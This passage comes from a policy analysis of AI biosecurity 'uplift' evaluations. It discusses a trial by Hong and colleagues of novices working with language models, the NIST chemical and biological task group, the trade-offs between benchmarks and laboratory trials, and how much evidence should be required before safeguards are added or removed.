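Switching to newer models was realistic, because a real novice would do the same. The comparison between the groups also remained fair, since random assignment doesn't depend on the models staying the same. But the result applies to a changing set of models from one summer, and nobody can tell how much any one of them contributed. Keeping the original models would have made the result easier to interpret, but those models were already out of date.

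The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By the time NIST published its draft that November, the models in the trial were more than a year old and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The participants' habits may also have been out of date, since people get more practice with AI models every year. An uplift result therefore needs a date, a list of models and a description of what the participants knew about using them. Without these, a later reader may apply it to a model that works quite differently.

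### The chemical and biological group

The Consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which NIST restarted in May 2026, could work on some of these problems. NIST doesn't mention uplift studies when describing it, but they clearly fall within the group's purpose of sharing new approaches to measurement and evaluation.

No public account of the group's earlier work on evaluation methods seems to exist, so people designing trials now can't learn from what the earlier members tried. The group isn't among the five working groups on NIST's June 2024 list, so it was probably set up later or began as part of another group.

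The most useful thing the group could share is data on how often people succeed at particular tasks without a model. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small mainly because nobody had reliable figures for this. Members that have run pilots, as some developers have, could compare results before anyone pays for another large study. A closed group suits this work because a list of dangerous procedures that novices find easy shouldn't be public. NIST could publish the success rates on harmless practice tasks, which are much less sensitive.

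### Trials or cheaper proxies

Hong and colleagues argue that claims about biological risk need to be checked in a physical laboratory. Models already outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge, yet access to them did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks. They suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Written tests also don't measure manual skill. On this view, a developer is guessing if it relies on a benchmark to claim that a model greatly increases risk or poses none.

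The main argument for relying on proxies is that they take less time. The sessions in this trial took 39 working days, not counting data analysis, whereas the EU Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. Hong and colleagues also took longer to get from the first session to publication than the six months the Code normally allows between reports on the most capable models. Developers who had to wait for a trial like this one would have to delay most releases or report on models they had already replaced.

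Proxies also differ in how much they leave out. A benchmark has no human participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives novices tasks on a computer, so it includes their difficulty in asking good questions but leaves out manual skills. A study like that is much easier to repeat when a new model comes out. Small laboratory pilots include the manual work, but the earlier ones that Hong and colleagues mention had ten or fewer participants.

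The two sides disagree most about whether a proxy that rises from one model to the next indicates that real uplift is rising too. Medicine has long faced the same problem. Doctors accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug will prevent strokes because many large trials have measured both. Hardly any trials have tested for such a link between AI benchmarks and laboratory work. The one by Hong and colleagues shows that nobody yet knows how to convert a benchmark score into an effect on people. It doesn't show that the benchmarks are wrong, since its interval leaves room for a substantial benefit.

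Evaluators could build up that knowledge without holding a trial for every model by running one large trial every year or two and putting the same models through the cheaper tests. Models released between trials would get only the cheaper tests. If one of them scored far above every model from past trials, evaluators would run the next trial early. This would still cost a lot, and the first few rounds would give only a rough conversion from test scores to trial results, but each trial would make the cheaper tests more useful.

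Until then, the evidence required should depend on the claim. A proxy such as a high benchmark score is enough to justify adding safeguards, because the developer can relax them later if they prove too cautious. A developer that wants to remove safeguards because a trial found no significant uplift needs much stronger evidence. A trial that would miss a doubling of the odds about two times in three is not enough.
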